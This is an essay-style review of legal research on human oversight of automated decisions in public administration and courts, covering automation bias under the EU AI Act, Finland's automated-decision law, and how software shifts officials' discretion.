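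Some evidence is more encouraging. The fair system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment improved on the professionals' unaided choices with regard to gender, although in that case the system was correcting the people. A case study of how lenders work, by the German internet research institute HIIG, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. It cannot show how many errors people prevented, but it fits Koulu's view that a person is most useful where the rules do not settle a case. Experimental research has also identified conditions that help. According to the EDPS, people rely less blindly on a system if their training exposes them to its failures, and it can help if they record their own judgement before they see the system's. A benefits agency could adopt both measures, although making independent judgements takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

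### What a duty of awareness can require

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act directly addresses automation bias by requiring providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU rule named a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and just put a warning in the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the warning works.

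A provider can design the screen and the instructions, but it cannot control whether the caseworker is tired or has 200 files to finish by five o'clock. The agency that deploys the system controls such conditions, which also contribute to automation bias, but its duties under Article 26 do not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read Article 26 together with Article 14, which would require the agency to address the causes it controls. Even this reading leaves a gap, because the Act mentions only awareness of the bias, and a lighter workload reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

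It is even harder to prove that a caseworker deferred to the software, because one confirmed refusal rarely shows whether the caseworker deferred or agreed. Experts could examine the time stamps and working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier regard as the most practical approach for now. But someone would still have to know what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. If the overseer lets the result stand, she may have trusted the machine too much, or she may have judged the selection fair after all, since EU discrimination law gives weight to context and relies less on such statistics.

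The duty could also push reviewers towards the opposite mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage overseers to reject too many outputs, which would harm the deployer and possibly the people whose cases the overseers decide. In the invented example, the caseworker's mistaken reversals made the final result worse, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already followed the advice less than they should have.

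This reading of the Act partly addresses Koulu's complaint that policy did not specify what must happen between the system and the overseer, but it does not resolve her worry about verification. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes the related point that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective.

### Judging review by its results

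The EDPS starts from the outcome. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm. A caseworker who examines every file and changes nothing for the better would fail this definition, however complete her log. The paper takes over four conditions from earlier research:

- The overseer has the means to intervene and override the system.
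- She has the information she needs to evaluate its decisions.
- She has agency, so that she can actually override a decision when appropriate.
- She has "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to reduce risks to the people affected.

Robodebt shows why the last condition, on the reviewer's intentions, is needed. Staff could in theory stop a debt notice, but managers wanted cases processed quickly. A reviewer's intentions depend on targets and promotion prospects as well as character, so the EDPS addresses most of its advice to organisations.

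In May 2026 it turned this advice into a self-assessment tool, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Several of its items correspond closely to the failures that Koulu's sources describe:

| Failure | Measure in the checklist |
|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Test staff periodically without the software |
| Boredom | Rotate tasks, insert artificial errors and record how staff respond |
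| Too little time | Cap the workload per shift and assign no other tasks during review |
| Blame on the reviewer | Look for root causes after a failure, and let staff halt the whole system without reprisals |
| An empty record | Measure error detection and overrides, sample the logs and report to management |

The idea of planting artificial errors comes from airport security, where software projects fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could similarly plant a wrong income figure, but a wrong judgement about hardship would be harder to plant because the people running the test might disagree about the right answer. Override rates are also hard to interpret, since a low rate can mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive.

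Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should also not be used until someone has fixed it, even if a human is expected to catch its errors. This rules out the software with 40 errors in the invented example. But the checklist is meant for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test. An institution could tick every box without changing much, producing another record of the kind Koulu distrusts.

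### Moving the duty to institutions

Green's remedy moves the main responsibility away from the caseworker. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight and rely on the machine's judgement.

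Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made, like the caseworker, from those who examine and correct decisions afterwards, like an auditor reading system logs. The auditor acts too late to prevent the first wrong refusal but can see the pattern across thousands of files that the caseworker cannot. Laux would design both roles assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His principles include limited terms, collective decisions and the possibility of a court challenge. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that monitors the combined results of human and machine.

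Two recent articles apply the idea to courts, where judges who use the software might otherwise have to oversee it too. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, and finds that oversight is too big a task for them alone. Banks would involve judges in a different way that protects judicial values more reliably. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over the software, and therefore proposes dedicated bodies to review the systems and influence their design.

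Of the replies to Koulu, this one deals best with Elish's problem, because the institution that chose the system has to answer for it. Green's version also meets Koulu's objection that policy-makers assume oversight protects people, since the agency would first have to show that it does. But a written justification can become a formality as easily as a caseworker's approval, particularly if few members of the public read it. An oversight body also doesn't decide individual cases, so someone must still judge whether the rent applicant's hardship is exceptional, with the software's proposal already on the screen.

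## What automation does to the discretion of officials and judges

Deciding whether the rent applicant's hardship is exceptional requires discretion. Koulu finds that procedural law both restrains and protects discretion. Lawmakers restrain it because it can produce arbitrary decisions, so judges answer personally for their rulings, work in public and face sanctions if they misuse their power. Lawmakers protect it, through the independence and impartiality of judges, because a fair decision sometimes departs from the standard one. A custody judge can order an unusual arrangement without asking a minister, but she has to explain it in a judgment that a higher court may overturn. Koulu adds that courts renew the law through precedents, many of which begin with an error, a conflict or an exception.

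Discretion requires time as well as legal permission. Rouvroy points out that delays can be useful, and Koulu connects pauses in a procedure with intuitive thinking, which is hard to write into a specification. A caseworker who waits two days for a payslip rereads the file when it arrives and may notice something she missed. If software fetches the income figure immediately, this rereading disappears, even though nobody decided to abolish it.

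### What earlier computers did to office work

Koulu sees today's software as part of a longer movement towards measuring and standardising administrative work, so she draws on studies of much older computers. Kenneth Laudon's *Computers and Bureaucratic Reform* (1974) examined their use in American public administration. By her account, the consequences depended on who set a system's aims. When a central authority outside the organisation set them, the project tended to focus on saving money, central control and the surveillance of employees, while organisations that set their own aims tended to work on the quality of their internal processes. Laudon also found that control passed from public organisations to central data banks, and that employees with close ties to each other were more likely to resist. Reformers of the time liked computers partly because they seemed to offer efficiency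 without a political fight over goals or power.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) described how automation broke skilled work into tasks that required no prior skill, which weakened employees' sense of control. Koulu cautiously infers that legal decision-makers might experience a similar loss. The inference is more convincing for caseworkers than for judges, whose independence makes their jobs harder to redesign.

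### Where the decision goes

Koulu makes three observations about automated legal decisions. The first is that designers and legal experts, who set the parameters in advance, take over part of what "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with the public, used to decide. She calls this a type of "non-decision making".

Suppose a benefit rule denies rent support to anyone with an income above €1,400 a month, unless refusal would cause exceptional hardship. A caseworker can apply "exceptional hardship" to whatever she finds in a file, but software needs explicit conditions. A project team therefore programs the system to refuse anyone who has an income above €1,400, medical costs below €300 and no eviction notice. Months later, a woman with an income of €1,450 applies because she has taken in two children after her sister's death. She has no medical costs and no eviction notice, so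 the system refuses her, although the team never considered whether a case like hers would be exceptional hardship.

Other designs would have treated her differently:

| What the team builds | Who weighs her hardship |
|---|---|
| The fixed conditions above | Nobody |
| The same conditions, with a caseworker confirming each refusal | The caseworker, if the file mentions the children |
| A box for "other circumstances" that sends the file to a caseworker | The caseworker |
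| A form with no space for circumstances | Nobody, and no record shows that the question arose |

Second, officials had little freedom even before the software arrived, because decrees, internal guidelines and office habits had long limited them. If the agency's handbook already defined hardship by medical costs and eviction notices, the team only copied that definition, and a caseworker would probably have refused the woman too, though the caseworker could at least have asked her supervisor for an exception. Any estimate of how much discretion automation removes therefore has to start from what officials actually did, which can't be learned from the statute.

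Third, designers model systems on existing human tasks without examining what the tasks were for. For example, an agency might require applicants to sign a form in front of an official. Electronic identification confirms their identity at least as well, but the visit also let the official notice when someone could not read the form. To follow Koulu's advice to automate functions instead of tasks, a designer would first have to discover this second function.

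### Being heard

Koulu thinks the encounter with a judge gives substance to the right to be heard and to equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. For a judge, written reasons are the main proof that this encounter took place. A custody judgment that answers the father's argument about the children's school shows him that the judge listened, and he needs this most if he has lost. The reasons must be specific enough to show that the judge considered what she heard.

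Written reasons may matter less to the parties. Koulu takes *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, to show that people feel heard when they can speak their mind, whether or not they receive written reasons. An agency could send the woman a detailed refusal without ever giving her a chance to mention the children, or it could let her talk for half an hour and then send a standard paragraph. Written reasons have also become weaker proof that an official considered the application, since a language model can write a fluent answer to every point in an application that no official has read.

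Koulu concedes that many court and agency decisions are routine and need neither discretion nor an encounter, and that the human is "already out of the loop" in these cases. She cites Dory Reiling's work on Dutch civil courts, which resolve most cases in writing. Koulu thinks the encounter and discretion become decisive in exceptional circumstances. This is sensible, but someone has to recognise that a case is exceptional. The woman's application looks routine until somebody asks why €1,450 is not enough for her, and an office that keeps conversations for exceptional cases has no reason to ask.

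### How Finland separates routine cases from the rest

Finland has written a similar distinction into law. Since 1 May 2023, a new chapter of its Administrative Procedure Act has governed decisions that no person checks and approves. The amending act, Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), allows an authority to decide a case automatically in either of two situations:

- nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration;
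- an official or another case handler has already assessed whatever does.

The second situation reverses the usual order of human oversight, in which the caseworker starts from the machine's proposal. Here, a caseworker would first judge the woman's hardship, and the software would then apply the remaining rules and issue the decision.

The software must follow rules based on the applicable law and on "advance consideration". The Finnish text uses the same noun, *harkinta*, for both advance and case-by-case consideration, and so openly describes the shift of discretion to an earlier stage that Koulu had observed. Officials must also decide beforehand which kinds of case require no consideration. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, warn that the choice and framing of rules can hide discretion, and that it is not always easy to tell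 whether a legal phrase calls for any. The team that reduced "exceptional hardship" to two conditions might sincerely believe that the rule involved no discretion, when the team had already exercised it in choosing those conditions.

Applicants receive some protection. The decision must state that the authority made it automatically, and the person concerned must be able to request a free review, which software generally may not decide. The review requirement does not apply if the authority grants a request that affects no other party, so approvals are easier to automate than refusals. The Finnish Immigration Service's guidance page *Automated decision* has listed citizenship and first residence permits for studies among the applications that its system may decide. Unlike other administrative decisions, an automated decision does not have to name a person who can give further information.

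The Finnish reform also deals with responsibility for decisions made earlier in the process. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had rejected an earlier plan to hold only a manager at the immigration service liable, calling it formal and artificial. Authorities must now document who is responsible for which tasks in preparing and controlling the system. Employees who are not civil servants have similar criminal liability when they carry out these tasks.

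Only rule-based software, not machine learning, may decide cases in this way, though this could change. The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) set up a study of the legal conditions for using AI in administrative procedure, due to run until the end of 2027. In its programme, the government promises to make automated decisions using AI possible.

Sweden chose a much simpler solution, a single provision that has been in force since 2018. It lists automated procedure alongside decisions by one or several officials and sets no limit based on discretion. General principles of administrative law still bind Swedish authorities, but Mäntylä and colleagues report that the courts have not addressed what restrictions follow from these principles. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes the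 provision as too simple and soon in need of revision.

### Who took part in writing the Finnish rules

For *Imaginaries of better administration* (2023), the sociologist Terhi Esko and Koulu read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the Finnish legislation was being prepared. They identified four visions of digital administration in the statements: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible. They concluded that the process served the authorities' need to legitimise automation they already used, presented technology as unproblematic, and lacked the citizen's perspective.

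The law's origins support part of this conclusion. Authorities had used automated procedures for years without a proper legal basis. The bill published by the Finnish Parliament aimed to enable automated decisions and provide the legal basis that the GDPR requires. Existing systems could run for another eighteen months before they had to meet the new conditions on review. Laudon's contrast does not quite fit this case. In his study, quality was favoured when authorities had a strong influence on the aims of their systems. Finnish authorities had that influence, but the people affected by the decisions were still absent.

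The study is evidence about the law's drafting, not about how the law works in practice. Koulu co-wrote it, so it is not an independent test of her argument. The final Act gives applicants notice and a right to review, but they have to use that right. According to the University of Helsinki page, people who do not understand a decision may not know when to complain, and errors then stay hidden.

### Whether oversight speeds up the loss

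Koulu's boldest suggestion is that turning decision-makers into overseers may itself contribute to the loss of discretion if oversight becomes rubber-stamping "without meaning". The suggestion also depends on what oversight is compared with. A caseworker who used to decide hardship claims herself loses some discretion if she now confirms the software's proposals, but she keeps more than she would under full automation. To show that oversight itself reduces discretion, one would have to separate the effect of the overseer's role from that of the software.

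Under Finnish law, adding a human overseer can make it lawful to use software in cases that call for discretion. The rule that reserves case-by-case consideration for people limits only decisions that nobody checks and approves. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) says that its system prepares a draft, which an officer then verifies and finalises. An authority that works this way is outside the new chapter's limits, and Mäntylä and colleagues note that machine learning remains possible in supporting tasks. The officer keeps her full legal power to weigh the case, and Article 22 of the GDPR requires her involvement to be genuine. But she begins with a draft, and Poland's employment services showed how workload and managers' disapproval can discourage overrides. It is plausible that officers in this position weigh cases less, but this evidence does not establish that Finnish officers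 do.

Automation could also protect discretion. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, a page from a Finnish justice agency, states that automation frees employees for customer service and for cases that need consideration. This is the agency's own account, and the savings could instead lead to fewer staff. But if it is right, discretion may be safer when software decides the simple cases alone than when officials spend their days confirming its decisions. Koulu's observation about handbooks also supports this view, because automation cannot take away freedom that officials did not have before.

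A field study could separate the two effects by comparing officials who decide hardship claims from the file alone with officials who are also given a draft decision for the same claims. Researchers would count how often each group departed from the standard result and check whether their reasons mentioned the applicant's circumstances.

### Human judgement as an untested assumption

The Finnish rule reserves discretion for humans, but its preparatory documents justify this only by referring to the requirements of the GDPR and national law. Ida Koivisto regards such limited justification as typical. She criticises the "naïve human exceptionalism" of legal thinking, as Leiden University (2026) summarises her argument, and proposes treating software, human legal work and even mindsets as "legal technologies". Lawyers would then have to explain what each contributes. The GDPR, for example, gives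 people a right to avoid certain decisions made by software alone, but no right to avoid a tired or prejudiced official.

The proposal is useful for comparing how well people and software apply a rule, but less helpful for assessing the encounter between a decision-maker and the person affected. A parent in a custody case may want to face a judge because the judge is a person, and a comparison of performance might miss that.

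In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Koivisto argue that researchers must assess the quality, timing and expertise of human input empirically instead of assuming that it works. They warn that unquestioned trust in people may entrench poor practices and hide improvements that well-designed automation could bring. They leave open whether the benchmark should be decision quality and error rates or something else.

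Koulu's article already allows for much of this, since her conclusions would hold even if software could also do the work. She does not ask whether software might sometimes use discretion better than an official. Her two concerns would also need different tests. Researchers could use error rates to test whether human discretion prevents serious injustice, but they would have to ask applicants whether they felt heard.

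### From the overseer to the screen

Koulu's later work pays more attention to the places and objects through which people deal with the law. Koulu (2024), in *In Search of Living Law*, borrows from the urban theorist Christopher Alexander, who recorded successful designs as reusable "patterns". One recommends public squares no more than about 15 to 25 metres across, because people can recognise faces and hear voices only over short distances. Koulu asks what courtrooms, case files and online forms would look like if their designers cared as much about interaction. She also observes that the AI Act makes design a means of legal protection, since overseers depend on the interface they are given. Applicants depend on their interface too. In the benefit example, a box for "other circumstances" would probably help the woman more than a second official reading the same incomplete file.

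She has since applied this approach to Finnish law-making. In April 2026 she and Suvi Sankari commented on a draft bill about AI in official advice. The draft would have deleted the condition that automated advice must not produce an authority's decision, and it presented this change as merely technical. The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026) objected that many legal remedies attach to a decision, so people need to know when advice ends and decision-making begins. If a chatbot tells the woman that her income is too high and she never applies, there is no refusal for anyone to review. The statement also argued that user-centred design is a legal duty and part of good administration.

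Koulu ends her 2020 article by noting that "oversight" can mean either supervision or a mistake. She considers making mistakes as characteristic of people as trying to prevent them, so the word names both the problem and the proposed solution. An agency could supervise every refusal it issues and still overlook the woman its chatbot turned away.
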